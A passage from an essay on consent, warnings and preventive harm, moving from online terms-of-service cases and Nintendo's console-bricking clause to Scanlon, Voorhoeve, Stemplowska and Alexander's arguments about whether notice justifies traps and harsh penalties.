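The majority held that the first screen gave poor notice and that the other two, even if their notice was good enough, didn't make clear which act would count as agreeing. "Three faulty notices do not equal a proper one," the judges wrote. Judge Bybee dissented, pointing to three visible notices and three clicks. He thought any sensible customer would have known she was signing up for something with terms attached.

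The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce another sign-in wrap seven weeks later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*. According to *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, one judge on the panel wrote separately to urge the court to rethink its earlier decisions. In his blog post *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman calls the "-wrap" taxonomy "trash" and points out that the judges still asked the ordinary questions about notice and assent after picking a label. Lower courts are not uniformly strict. In a second lawsuit against ClassPass, over credits that customers could not redeem, a district judge appears to have been more lenient, judging by Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026).

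Unlike the will-based view, a court's test does not depend on what Chabolla was thinking. The court asks what a reasonably prudent user would have noticed and whether the company could fairly infer assent from what Chabolla did. Even under this looser standard, a user must know that terms exist and be told that her particular act will count as accepting them.

A yard sign is most like a browsewrap, because the owner wants to treat mere presence as agreement. The comparison is a little unfair to her, since courts distrust browsewraps largely because visitors may never see the terms, and her sign is hard to miss. She could also follow *Berman* and add "by crossing this line you agree to receive a shock", which would tell visitors how she intends to interpret the crossing. But if the mugger put the same words on his notice, the nurse would still not have agreed to anything by walking home.

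### How few people read

The legal tests are based on the assumption that a conspicuous link gives people a fair chance to learn what they are accepting. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested what people do with that chance. They invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 people to sign up. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, as Sovern notes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They believed their university was helping a real company test its site before launch, according to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016).

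The researchers had planted absurd clauses in the terms of service. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

Seventy-four per cent of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which should take 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent 51 seconds on average, enough to read about a twentieth of the text. Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms and 98 per cent missed the planted clauses, which implies that most of those who refused had also missed the clause about their children.

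Students testing a site for their own university had reason to trust it, and probably read less than they would before signing a mortgage. But Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked real shoppers' visits to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies.

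The students in the NameDrop study treated the policies as a nuisance. Obar has since argued that companies share the blame with users, because companies design the screens so that the quickest way in skips the text. Oeldorf-Hirsch told UConn Today, her university's news service, that the practice of giving people notice and then leaving the choice to them is "broken".

On the will-based view, hardly anyone consents to the contents of online terms. Courts still enforce many of them, for reasons close to Scanlon's point about the gym, because a business can't be expected to know what each customer is thinking. This kind of assent may be enough to settle where a customer must bring a dispute over a gym subscription, but it is a weak justification for seriously harming someone, and nobody thinks it would be enough in the child's case.

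### Terms that fail even when the "yes" is clear

The first-born clause could be unenforceable even against someone who had read it. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage. European Union law has had a similar rule since 1993. A business also can't use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

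Section 65 of the Act also seems to count against the consent argument. When a term or notice is meant to limit a business's liability for negligence, a person is not treated as having accepted a risk merely because she agreed to the term or knew about it.

American law relies more on judges. A California court can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, considering both how the company obtained the agreement and how one-sided the result is. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* also says that public policy bars a term that frees a party from liability for harm it causes intentionally or recklessly. A person therefore cannot sign away in advance her complaints about whatever the other side may deliberately do to her. Boxing is still lawful because a boxer agrees to particular blows under known rules. An owner who set a machine to hurt people would need the kind of waiver that the rule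 bars.

### Nintendo's power to disable a console

In May 2025 the games company Nintendo emailed its customers about changes to its account agreement. Totilo (2025), in *Nintendo warns it may brick Switch systems*, counted just over 100 edits. The previous version, in force since 2021, prohibited users from modifying or reverse engineering Nintendo's services. The new one also prohibited bypassing the company's protections and allowed Nintendo to make an offender's device "permanently unusable in whole or in part". Most users probably never read the update, according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 agreement for Nintendo's new console, the Switch 2, gave the company the same power, according to BGR's *Yes, Nintendo Can Brick Your Switch 2*.

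In its agreement for the original Switch, Nintendo warns that an unauthorised modification may leave the console permanently unusable after an update. Like the hiker's warning about the cliff, this presents the damage as something that simply happens to people who tamper, although Nintendo writes the updates. In the 2025 clause, Nintendo says it will do the damage itself, so the clause is a threat as well as a warning.

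The same agreement for the original Switch treats a person as bound if she clicks "Accept" or merely uses the console. The click is ordinary clickwrap and would probably satisfy an American court. Binding people by use is closer to browsewrap.

Nintendo then took a milder step than the clause allowed. Some owners who had used the MiG Switch, a cartridge that loads copies of games from a memory card, found that their Switch 2 could no longer go online. They could still play offline, but a factory reset did not lift the ban, according to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*. On its support page, Nintendo calls such bans permanent and attributes them to a breach of the user agreements.

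Nintendo hardly needs anyone's consent to keep a console off its own servers, just as the yard owner needs none to lock her gate. It would need consent to justify disabling the console itself, which the customer bought. BGR concludes from the agreement that customers do not truly own their consoles, but the line it quotes covers only the software, which "is licensed, not sold". So the more drastic the measure, the more Nintendo would have to rely on a click that few people thought about.

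Procon-SP, the consumer agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo, challenged clauses in Nintendo's agreement as abusive even though users had clicked to accept it. AnimeNew's *Procon-SP notifies Nintendo about abusive clauses in contract* dates the agency's notice to 13 May 2025, while Nintendo Wire (2025) dates the complaint to 25 June and reports that Nintendo of America promised an answer within 20 days. The agency also objected to the agreement's limits on lawsuits, arguing that Brazilian consumers have a right to sue individually or as a group. American courts usually enforce such limits when they are part of an arbitration clause.

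Nintendo gave its British customers different wording, which TechRadar describes as less drastic. Australia's consumer regulator had already won a court case against the games company Valve over its refund policy, but it would not take a position on Nintendo when journalists asked, according to Startup Daily.

Over a weekend in September 2026, Nintendo's system banned Switch 2 owners around the world who had apparently done nothing wrong. They lost access to updates, the online shop, multiplayer games and games they had bought as downloads. Support staff first blamed illegal software and later a system fault, and by Monday the bans were disappearing, according to The News International's *Nintendo Switch 2 bans lifted after mass 'false ban' incident* (2026). Nintendo made no public statement, so the explanation comes from what its staff told callers, as GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch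 2 online bans* points out.

Suppose one of these owners had read the whole agreement and sincerely accepted it. She would have agreed that Nintendo could act against her if she broke the rules, but not if its servers made a mistake, so her consent would not answer her complaint. She would need a way to tell someone about the mistake, which is a matter of procedural notice and appeals.

A second-hand buyer is in an even worse position. Nintendo Wire reports that one person bought an opened Switch 2 and found that it was already banned because of the previous owner's conduct. Consent is personal, so the first owner could give up only his own claims. The buyer might count as accepting the agreement by using the console, but the ban was in place before she first switched it on.

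## Could the warned person have avoided the harm? Scanlon's account and its critics

The man who climbed into the yard for his drone never agreed to the shock, but he could have avoided it by ringing the bell. Many people would hold him, in Scanlon's term, "substantively responsible" for it for that reason alone. Scanlon explains in detail how merely having a choice could take away someone's complaint.

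### Moving the waste

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) imagines a town where hazardous waste has lain for years in an illegal dump near people's homes. It will eventually seep into the water supply if left there, so officials decide to dig it up and move it to a safer site. Digging will release some of the chemicals into the air, however careful they are. They fence off both sites, post guards and large signs, wet the material down, cover the trucks, and work when few people are about. They use newspapers, letters, radio, television and sound trucks to tell everyone to stay indoors. Anyone who does so is safe, but a few of those who don't will suffer lung damage because they are unusually sensitive to the chemicals.

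Four people go outside:

- A man never hears about the danger, despite all the announcements, and goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings but doesn't take them seriously. She is curious about the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
- Another woman takes the warnings seriously, but it is a perfect day for an outdoor project she cares about a great deal. Given her age and health, she decides that the project is worth the risk.
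- Another man hears the warnings and then forgets. He is exercising in his yard, breathing hard, when the trucks go by.

The officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, yet the walker and the fence-climber seem to be in different positions. The officials can at most tell the walker that there was a limit to what they had to spend on reaching him. The climber seems to have only herself to blame. An obvious explanation, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, is that she knew how to stay safe, passed up the chance, and so gave up her right to complain. This view does not depend on fault. The woman with the outdoor project wronged nobody and was not even foolish, yet she seems as responsible for her injury as the climber is for hers.

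Scanlon rejects this view, partly because of the forgetful man, who never decided to run a risk. If the officials did enough to warn him, he seems to have no better complaint than the climber. Like her, he had the choice of staying safe, under good conditions for making it. For Scanlon, having that choice is what counts, and the climber's decision matters only as evidence that she had it. The walker did not have that choice, so he was worse placed than the others even though the officials did nothing wrong.

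Scanlon argues that the Forfeiture View doesn't follow from his own moral theory, contractualism, on which an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. It may seem to follow, because someone who could easily have avoided a harm seems to have no reasonable objection to a principle that lets others expose them to it. But Scanlon says we have to assess principles in advance, for many situations, knowing that we often choose badly and sometimes do so knowingly. It is therefore reasonable to want some protection against our own mistakes, and the yard owner can't give the man's injury no weight just because he could have stayed out.

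### Why anyone would want the choice

Scanlon gives three kinds of reason for wanting what happens to us to depend on our choices. The most familiar are instrumental. A diner who orders her own food is more likely to get something she likes, although if she can't read the menu she may do better to let a friend order. Other reasons are representational. A man wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even if she would choose better, because then the present reflects his feelings about her. There are also symbolic reasons. A teenager whose mother insists on choosing her clothes may feel humiliated even if the clothes are nice, because people expect someone her age to choose for herself.

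Having a choice can also be bad for a person. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi officer makes a mother decide which of her two children will live. It would have been better for her if he had decided, because then the result could not have seemed to show that she loved one child more.

Only instrumental reasons apply to the waste, since nobody values the opportunity to breathe poison. Like the fence and the covered trucks, the warning is useful because it makes injury less likely. Symbolic reasons don't seem to support the yard owner's sign either. She might say that it treats visitors as adults who can decide for themselves, but it is hard to see why anyone would feel slighted at not being offered the chance of a shock.

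Even if a warning is just one more safeguard, we often leave people to look after themselves once they have had one. Scanlon explains this as a division of labour. Most of us care more about our own safety than other people do, so we usually make good use of a warning. We also don't want others supervising us, or the trouble and expense of supervising them.

### As much protection as one could ask for

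Scanlon thinks that even after a person has been warned, we still have to ask whether the chance to choose something safer, given the circumstances and the alternatives, was as much protection as she could reasonably ask for. Showing that she took the risk voluntarily does not answer that, because the question is about what other people owed her.

The answer depends on how bad the harm is, how many people the warning will fail to protect, and how burdensome it would be to do more. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, the announcements reach 99 per cent of them, and one in ten of the rest goes outside. Ten people will then breathe the dust. If a second round of sound trucks would halve that number, the officials might reasonably skip it when the dust causes only sore throats, but probably not when it causes permanent lung damage.

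If resources are scarce enough, officials may not owe people even a warning. In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska imagines a country at war that is too poor for leaflets or fences and has to move hazardous waste as soon as possible. Someone who breathes the dust may have no complaint, even though nobody gave her a chance to avoid it.

When more protection would cost little, however, a warning is a poor substitute for it. Voyiakis (2017), in *Causation and opportunity in tort*, imagines a city that could seal off a dangerous building at little cost but instead tells everyone where it is. Every citizen can now stay away, but the decision is still terrible because people forget, mishear, underestimate dangers and overestimate themselves. If sealing the building would take too long, telling everyone may be the best policy. Voyiakis also imagines a city with many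 forgetful residents, where the phone networks could send regular reminders for almost nothing. A forgetful resident there might have a fair complaint about receiving only one message.

A person's ability to avoid a harm is also not enough to justify it, and Judge Sherman rejected that argument for spring guns. Voyiakis gives the example of a law that punishes speakers at public rallies who continue after the authorities tell them to stop. Any speaker can avoid the penalty by stopping, but that doesn't justify the law.

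A painted line with a sign and a padlock on the gate are both cheap, but the padlock also stops a child who can't read. An owner who could easily have fitted a padlock and didn't has given visitors less protection than they could reasonably ask for, however good her sign is.

### The warning that made her curious

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon added to the case that the climber went to the site only because the warning had aroused her curiosity, so she would have been better off without it. Voorhoeve argues in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* that the account fails in this case, because if a warning is valuable only for making injury less likely, this one had negative value for her.

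He calls her Curious and the uninformed man Walker, and has the officials choose between policies that will predictably injure one or the other, though they don't know who that person will be. Inform Everyone sends a plain warning to every resident. Vivid Warning uses frightening images that persuade everyone who sees them, but the images are so expensive that the warning misses one person. Voorhoeve later adds a third policy, Low Emissions, in which the officials pay to cover the work and again can't warn everyone.

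| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Warned, stays indoors | Warned, goes to look, severe permanent lung damage |
| Vivid Warning | Never hears, severe permanent lung damage | Warned, stays indoors |
| Low Emissions | Never hears, unpleasant cough for a week | Warned, stays indoors |

Most people would choose Inform Everyone over Vivid Warning, because Curious could have avoided her injury and Walker could not. Scanlon explains this by saying that we should judge a warning by what people in general have reason to value, and people generally do better with a warning. He uses this general standard because other people don't have to satisfy all of our particular preferences, and because finding out everyone's peculiarities would be a great burden.

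Voorhoeve replies that the first reason allows officials to ignore Curious's wish to see the site but not the damage to her lungs. The second fails because the officials already know that someone will react as she does. Governments routinely use such knowledge, for example when they replace written warnings on cigarette packets with pictures because pictures work better.

The Forfeiture View gives the right answer here, and Voorhoeve thinks it survives Scanlon's objections. The case of the forgetful man shows only that someone can lose a complaint without a conscious choice, which is compatible with the claim that a conscious choice is always enough to lose one. But the view goes wrong when the alternative is Low Emissions. Almost nobody would accept its implication that the officials should still pick Inform Everyone because Curious can't complain about her ruined lungs and Walker could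 complain about his cough.

Voorhoeve therefore suggests assessing people's situations by two measures. If someone is informed and capable of choosing, we look at how good her options are and how likely she is to choose badly among them. If someone could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the harm, we look at what happens to him. Curious, who has the chance to stay safe, is better off than Walker, who is certain to suffer lung damage, so Inform Everyone beats Vivid Warning. But being strongly tempted towards a terrible injury is worse than having a week's cough, so Low Emissions beats Inform Everyone. This view gives avoidable harms some weight, but less than unavoidable ones.

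Voyiakis defends Scanlon by arguing that Walker had no opportunity to protect himself, while someone forgetful could at least have taken precautions against forgetting. How far a principle should allow for a person's weaknesses depends on how much that would burden everyone else. That seems right about the burden on others, but it doesn't fully answer Voorhoeve, who had asked why an opportunity that only made things worse for Curious should have any value for her.

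Voorhoeve's criticism matters for the yard because an owner often learns how people react to her sign. If she knows that local teenagers treat it as a dare, she can't honestly count it as protection for them.

### Warnings and vaccines

Stemplowska gives a real parallel to Curious, citing a letter to *Nature* about a tsunami that forecasters expected to reach Sydney on the morning of 28 February 2010. Despite warnings on television and radio, hundreds of people stood on the beaches waiting for it, and some swam out to meet it.

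She assumes that everything people do results from causes that were in place before they were born. Scanlon wants his account to hold even if this is true, so he can't define a good enough opportunity as one that would actually have saved the person. Instead, he compares a warning to a vaccine, building on work by the philosopher Johann Frick. If a vaccine is 95 per cent effective and nobody can find out in advance for whom it will fail, officials who give it to everyone reduce each person's risk. But a lottery that gives 95 per cent of people a perfect vaccine and the rest a placebo does nothing for those who get the placebo. Scanlon thinks that Curious is like someone for whom the imperfect vaccine failed, while Walker is like someone who got the placebo.

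Stemplowska disagrees for three reasons. First, we often know in advance who will ignore a warning, and telling a two-year-old that the biscuit in the cupboard is poisoned does not protect her. Second, a warning that draws someone into danger is more like a vaccine that always prevents the disease but causes fatal suicidal thoughts in 5 per cent of the people who take it. Third, before anyone is injected, each person has a 95 per cent chance of immunity under either scheme, so it is not clear that the imperfect vaccine protects people better than the lottery. She concludes that if Walker keeps his complaint, Curious should keep hers.

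The lottery argument is the weakest of these because officials who run a lottery decide to leave some people without the vaccine, while nobody decides whose vaccine will fail. The biscuit argument is very strong against a yard owner who knows that small children live next door.

Stemplowska would hold fewer people responsible than Scanlon does. Her examples include drivers who text at the wheel in a country with free health care. If they crash, they expect others to bear costs that nobody should have to bear for them, and they disregard those people's interests. She thinks this attitude can make them substantively responsible even if it has causes outside their control. The test is hard to apply to the yard, because the injured man would be asking the person who installed the machine to pay.

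Someone who is substantively responsible may still be entitled to help. Scanlon and Stemplowska agree that the climber has not lost her claim to medical treatment just because she has no complaint about her exposure. Similarly, if the man in the yard collapses after the shock, the owner can't leave him there just because he read the sign.

### When is an alternative reasonable?

Most people would not say that someone could have avoided a harm if avoiding it would have been unreasonably burdensome. Hyams (2019) gives several examples in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*. In one, a woman stays in a county with rare earthquakes because moving to a county with even fewer would be expensive, and an earthquake destroys her house. In another, a man keeps walking through a storm instead of lying down, and lightning strikes him. Both took a risk, but neither seems to have lost any claim to help.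 Philosophers who think that risky choices weaken a person's claims on others therefore often add that the person must have had a reasonable alternative.

Hyams argues that nobody has justified this condition. He examines three attempts:

- **Authorship.** Perhaps a person with no reasonable alternative is not really the author of what she does. But Harry Frankfurt described someone who acts entirely on his own, although another person would have forced him to do the same thing if he had been about to choose differently. He had no alternative at all, and many philosophers still regard him as the author of his act.
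- **Voluntariness.** Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. But the woman in the earthquake county may like her home perfectly well. Her choice then counts as voluntary, and we would have to hold her responsible for losing the house.
- **A denied claim.** Perhaps people have a claim to a reasonable option, and we should not hold them to choices they made without it. Richard Arneson imagines a man who is determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic, which the rain then spoils. It turns out that there was no umbrella for him to take. This hardly strengthens his claim to compensation, since he would have left it at home anyway.

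If we limited the denied claim to people who would have taken the reasonable option, we would have to decide which option to imagine, because the man at the picnic might have refused an umbrella but accepted a raincoat. Hyams concludes that people who base responsibility on risky choices must find a better justification for the condition, distrust our reactions to such cases, or give up their theory.

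Scanlon is less exposed to this argument because he starts from the value of the choice a person had, not from the fact that she made it. A choice between bad options is worth little to her, so he doesn't need a separate condition. But he still has to say how good the options must be before she can't reasonably ask for more. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon admits that he is still struggling with a more general version of this problem, which is how much moral content is already built into claims about reasonable rejection. If we must decide whether an intruder has a complaint before we can tell what he may reasonably ask for, the account won't help us decide.

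An owner who put up no sign might use the umbrella argument and say that the burglar would have ignored one. Scanlon can reply that people in general have reason to want the protection of a sign, so the owner failed to give the burglar something he was due. The owner could also rarely know what a stranger would have done.

### From the dump to the yard

The officials in Scanlon's case did not create the danger they are dealing with, and moving the waste protects everyone's water, including the climber's. They can't move it without releasing some dust. The yard owner could protect her lawnmower with a lock or an alarm, and nobody would risk a shock if she had not installed the machine. This difference matters even on the Forfeiture View because, as Voorhoeve points out, its defenders would presumably let people complain if there was no good reason to connect the harm to the option they chose.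 Chemistry and wind connect the harm to the climber's choice, but the yard owner makes the connection herself, so she has to give a good reason for it.

She also means the shock to happen to whoever crosses the line. Scanlon discusses this difference by comparing the removal of the waste with criminal punishment. In both cases, the authorities create a risk for the sake of an important goal, publicise the risk, and hope that nobody will get hurt. But when someone breaks the law, they harm him on purpose. The officials' plan has not gone wrong if the wind blows the dust away from the climber, whereas a machine that fails to shock a burglar who crosses the line has not done what the owner bought it for. Scanlon thinks harming someone intentionally is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent harm, so punishment needs a stronger justification than the removal of the waste. The same should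 be true of the machine.

Moving the waste makes it dangerous to use streets and gardens that people have every right to use, whereas a law against theft makes dangerous only something that nobody was entitled to do. This difference would help the owner if her machine shocked only thieves, but the machine would also shock people who had a right to come in. Scanlon gives the example of a law that punishes anyone who sells impure milk, however careful they were. Such a law is harder to justify because it creates a risk for honest dairies, which have a right to sell milk.

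The owner can say that a real burglar gave up his right not to be shocked by crossing the line only if she first shows that she was allowed to attach a shock to crossing it. Scanlon makes a similar point about punishment. A person who intentionally commits a crime lays down his right not to suffer the prescribed penalty, but only if the system of punishment is justified, so this can't be part of the justification. Nor can the owner claim that it is a good thing for burglars to suffer. In his 2025 book, Scanlon still maintains that it is never good in itself for anyone to suffer a loss, whatever they have done.

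His test applies to the yard but is harder to pass there. The officials could add safeguards around the waste but could not make the chemicals harmless, whereas the owner chose how much her machine would hurt. A visitor can therefore reasonably ask for a weaker shock as well as a clearer sign. If half the voltage would keep out nearly as many people, the sign doesn't justify using the full amount.

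## Do warned wrongdoers take a fair gamble? Alexander's and Quinn's machines

Under Scanlon's test, a burglar can complain that the yard owner could have used half the voltage. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thinks a warned burglar has no such complaint. In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) he argues that anyone who knowingly does wrong after fair notice has made a bet and lost, and can't object to the size of the stake. If he is right, "you were warned" is close to a complete answer, and the owner could permissibly have set her machine to kill.

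### From the gallows to the moat

Alexander thinks punishment often has two aims. One is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and he accepts that this limits the penalty to what the offender's culpability warrants. The other is to prevent violations of people's rights. He compares this to locking a door or putting valuables in a safe, precautions that aren't limited by what a thief deserves.

Alexander starts with the hanging of pickpockets in Victorian England, though he admits he doesn't know whether it happened. Most people he asked considered it excessive. He then describes a satellite that detects every crime and reads the offender's mind. The society that launched it has criminalised only clear violations of other people's rights, and has told everyone what the satellite does. If an offender knew that he was committing a crime and had no excuse, such as duress or youth, a ray from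 the satellite destroys him at once. Nobody can stop it once it has detected the crime. The penalty for deliberate overparking is the same as for murder.

Anyone who objects to hanging pickpockets will probably object to the satellite. Alexander tries to weaken that reaction with examples of thieves who die while stealing. A burglar phones a householder to say that he will break in that night, that he has a very bad heart, and that the strain of searching may kill him. He asks the householder to leave the valuables in plain sight. The householder hides them on a high closet shelf, goes out, and comes home to find the burglar dead. Another thief, who can't swim, writes to the owner of a castle that he will try to get in as soon as it is empty, and that his death will be the owner's fault unless the owner drains the moat. A third says he will climb after some jewels if their owner puts them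 on top of an unscalable cliff, and the owner puts them there.

Hardly anyone thinks that the householder must leave his valuables out or that the castle owner must drain the moat, and Alexander says that the satellite case has the same structure. In each case, someone bent on violating another person's rights goes ahead despite knowing of a condition that makes the attempt deadly for him, though not for anyone innocent. Alexander writes that the trap is "only one for the wary".

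He then looks for a difference that would condemn the gallows and spare the moat:

- **The chance of escape.** Pickpockets often get away with it, whereas the satellite never misses. But the people he polled said it would make no difference if the satellite detected only one crime in three, or if one thief in three could swim the moat.
- **Mistakes.** Courts convict innocent people. They do so in murder cases too, so this is a reason for caution about all severe penalties. It doesn't show that petty crimes should carry lighter ones.
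- **Delay.** A hanging comes long after the theft. But a householder might guard his valuables with a snake whose venom takes a year to kill, and nobody he asked thought that a delay mattered.
- **Protection of the property.** The moat stops the thief before he reaches the jewels, and the hanging doesn't. Alexander imagines a diamond with a notice saying that it contains a bomb and will blow up any thief who has read the notice. The explosion destroys the diamond as well, so it can't save it. He admits that this is a real difference but cannot see why it should matter to the thief's complaint.

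The remaining difference is that a judge can still show mercy, and Alexander finds this one much harder to dismiss.

His evidence so far is an informal poll that changes one feature at a time. If people's reactions stay the same when he alters the odds, and again when he alters the delay, he has shown that neither feature is decisive alone, but several features could still matter together.

### Five minutes to leave the lawn

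Alexander concludes that preventive harm must meet only two conditions. His wrongful act principle requires that the person harmed had no right to do the act that triggers the harm. His notice principle requires that the person had adequate notice of the harm before acting. If both conditions are met, he thinks the harm is permissible even if it exceeds what the wrongdoer deserves, and even if a smaller harm would prevent the wrong equally well. He therefore drops both proportionality and necessity as requirements.

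He applies this to a small-town sheriff who finds five hundred sunbathers trespassing on the courthouse lawn. The sheriff could carry them off himself, which would exhaust him, or hire deputies, which would drain the town's budget. Alexander says the sheriff may instead put a machine gun on the courthouse roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start spraying the lawn in five minutes, and leave. If the sheriff may do that, Alexander says, then "conceivably" he may fire the gun himself, and the town council may make death by machine gun the penalty for trespassing on the lawn, as long as people have time to hear about the ordinance and get off the grass.

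Alexander accepts the sheriff case as a consequence of his theory, though most readers will think it refutes the theory. Farrell calls it a "very odd view" that a warning could license death for every act of aggression. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) calls this kind of theory the Extreme Account and objects that it would let us justify almost any violence by threatening it first. But disliking the conclusion doesn't show where the argument goes wrong, and anyone who condemns the gun but allows the moat still has to explain the difference between them.

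Alexander's deeper argument is that respecting autonomy means letting competent adults give away or gamble away what they deserve. A man who stakes his savings at cards and loses them ends up with less than he deserves, but nobody has wronged him. Crime is a gamble too. A terrible penalty makes it a poor gamble but still a fair one, because the criminal knows the terms and can avoid the risk by not committing the crime. Alexander adds that if people could not lose such bets, they could not keep their winnings either.

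But the card player's opponent had a right to offer the game at those stakes, and the dispute is about whether the sheriff has a right to offer his. Alexander answers that we may make a gamble riskier if it was wrong to undertake. That is the wrongful act principle again, so the comparison with cards gives it no independent support. (Alan Goldman had objected in 1979 that the harm needs its own justification, and Alexander replied that Goldman had merely asserted this.) The sheriff also ignores a limit on real gambling, which is that nobody may collect on a bet in which a man staked his life, even though a casino may take his savings.

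Alexander considers the objection that harsh penalties would fall mainly on foolhardy people who underestimate risks. He thinks the objection amounts to denying that wrongdoers can gamble fairly at all. But someone can believe a reckless sunbather made his own choice and still think the sheriff, knowing how many people are reckless, should have threatened something milder.

Thirty-two years later, Alexander's *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?* (2012) criticised the philosopher Victor Tadros's theory for leading to "gross mismatches of punishment and culpability". Alexander was not retracting his earlier view, since Tadros rejects desert altogether and Alexander never did. But it is hard to think of a grosser mismatch than the one in the courthouse lawn example.

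### Is the gun like the moat?

Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, discusses a version of the argument in which Alexander moves his rose bushes to an island surrounded by sharks. If he may do that, he may presumably build a shark-filled moat at home. Cogley replies that Alexander uses an existing danger on the island but creates a new one by building the moat.

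That difference probably isn't enough by itself. A twelve-foot garden wall is as artificial as a moat, and a burglar who falls off it and breaks his neck has no claim against the owner for building it. How the danger protects the property seems more important. A wall keeps thieves out by being hard to climb, and would do so just as well with a mattress at the bottom. An ordinary moat would work just as well with a lifeguard on the bank to pull out anyone who was drowning. The satellite and the sheriff's gun protect property only by killing people or deterring them with the prospect of being killed. Crocodiles belong with the gun, because tame ones would make a moat no harder to cross.

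This also explains why the burglar with the weak heart seems to have no complaint. The householder put his valuables on a high shelf, as he might have done if no burglar had phoned. Suppose instead that he owns a safe the burglar could never open, but scatters his jewels around the attic because he hopes the search will be fatal. He has still only hidden his own property after being warned that the thief is determined to come, but it is less clear that he has done nothing wrong.

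Nino (1986) separates the cases differently. He counts the satellite's killings as legal punishment, a public measure, unlike the precautions private people take to protect themselves. This distinction fits the satellite and the town council's ordinance, but it does not settle what a private owner may do with a gun.

Alexander's machines also never make mistakes. He stipulates that all of them, including the dogs and spring guns, pose no threat to anyone who is ignorant of them, is mistaken about the facts or the law, or has an excuse. The sheriff's gun can't meet this condition because it sprays the whole lawn. If one sunbather in a hundred is asleep, deaf or unable to understand English, the gun will shoot five people who never had a chance to gamble. Farrell (1995), in *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, points out that no real device would harm only wilful wrongdoers, and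 that everyone would know it. Anyone who switched one on would therefore have to justify both the mistaken harms and the fear of them. How many mistakes might be tolerable is a separate question. Alexander's argument permits none, because the notice principle has to hold for each person harmed.

Alexander does see a problem for the wrongful act principle in speed bumps. A speed bump jolts a driver who is rushing a sick passenger to hospital just as hard as one who is showing off, even though the first driver may be morally required to speed. Alexander suggests that the authorities could compensate such drivers for the damage, but compensation would be a poor remedy for anyone the sheriff had shot.

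### The whistle

To test whether mercy matters, Alexander imagines an owner who returns to his castle and finds crocodiles attacking a trespasser in the middle of the moat. The trespasser knew about the crocodiles. The owner has a whistle that will call them off, and Alexander asks whether he must blow it.

Alexander doesn't say whether an owner who can stop the machine must do so. He thinks that if the owner must, we have a strong incentive to build machines that nobody can stop, and if not, our whole idea of excessive punishment is in doubt.

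The owner surely must blow it. That takes one breath, and he can have the man arrested on the bank. The warning was supposed to keep this trespasser out, but it has already failed, which letting him die can't change.

Someone who has set a harm in motion and can easily stop it is deciding, while it goes on, whether it will be completed. If a driver forgets the handbrake on a hill and is standing beside the open door as the car starts to roll towards a pedestrian, she can't describe what follows as merely the result of her earlier mistake, because she can still reach the brake. Likewise, the owner can't say that only the crocodiles are doing anything, because he put them there. A passing stranger with a whistle could perhaps say that, though we would think badly of him.

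That is why a harm the owner can still call off is his present act. When he stocked the moat with crocodiles, he didn't know who would come or why, and he could hope that nobody would. Now he can see the intruder, hear him shouting, and tell whether he is a thief or a fourteen-year-old on a dare. Once the owner arrives with the whistle, the harm is no longer automated. He needs a reason to let this particular person die, and the warning gives him at most a reason for having kept crocodiles.

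Operators who trust their equipment also make a decision of this kind. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to rely on it. Their decision was a terrible mistake, but they made it at the time, whereas nobody makes such a decision when a spring gun goes off in an empty wood.

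Alexander ends his argument with two objections that he says he is not prepared to answer. One is that a penalty within our control is a risk only from the wrongdoer's point of view. According to this objection, we decide whether to impose the penalty after he has acted, so the harm results from our choice rather than from his gamble.

The other objection is that people are naturally reluctant to punish someone far more than he deserves, and wrongdoers count on this. If the punisher goes ahead, the wrongdoer will have underestimated the risk in a way that makes the gamble unfair. Some of the sunbathers would surely hear the warning and stay on the lawn anyway, because they could not believe that a sheriff would let hundreds of people die to protect some grass.

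Neither objection applies to a machine that nobody can stop, at least if everyone knows this. Alexander therefore says that if the objections are sound, we have an incentive to put punishment "in the hands of monsters or Doomsday Machines".

But having an incentive to do something doesn't justify doing it. If the castle owner must blow the whistle when he has it, he can't escape that duty by throwing the whistle into the moat before he goes on holiday. Likewise, a driver who cuts her own brake cables can't excuse a crash by saying she was unable to stop. Judge Sherman made much the same point in 1840 about owners who set a spring gun and went home. Giving up control in advance is often harmless and sometimes sensible. A bank, for example, fits a time lock so that robbers have nothing to gain by threatening the manager. But the time lock doesn't injure anyone while the manager is powerless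 to stop it.

### Quinn's devices

Warren Quinn used imaginary machines to build a theory of punishment. He begins his paper by asking how a state gets the right to punish adults, since locking up an adult or taking his property would ordinarily violate his rights. Parents may punish children because they are responsible for bringing them up, but a state has no such responsibility for its adult citizens.

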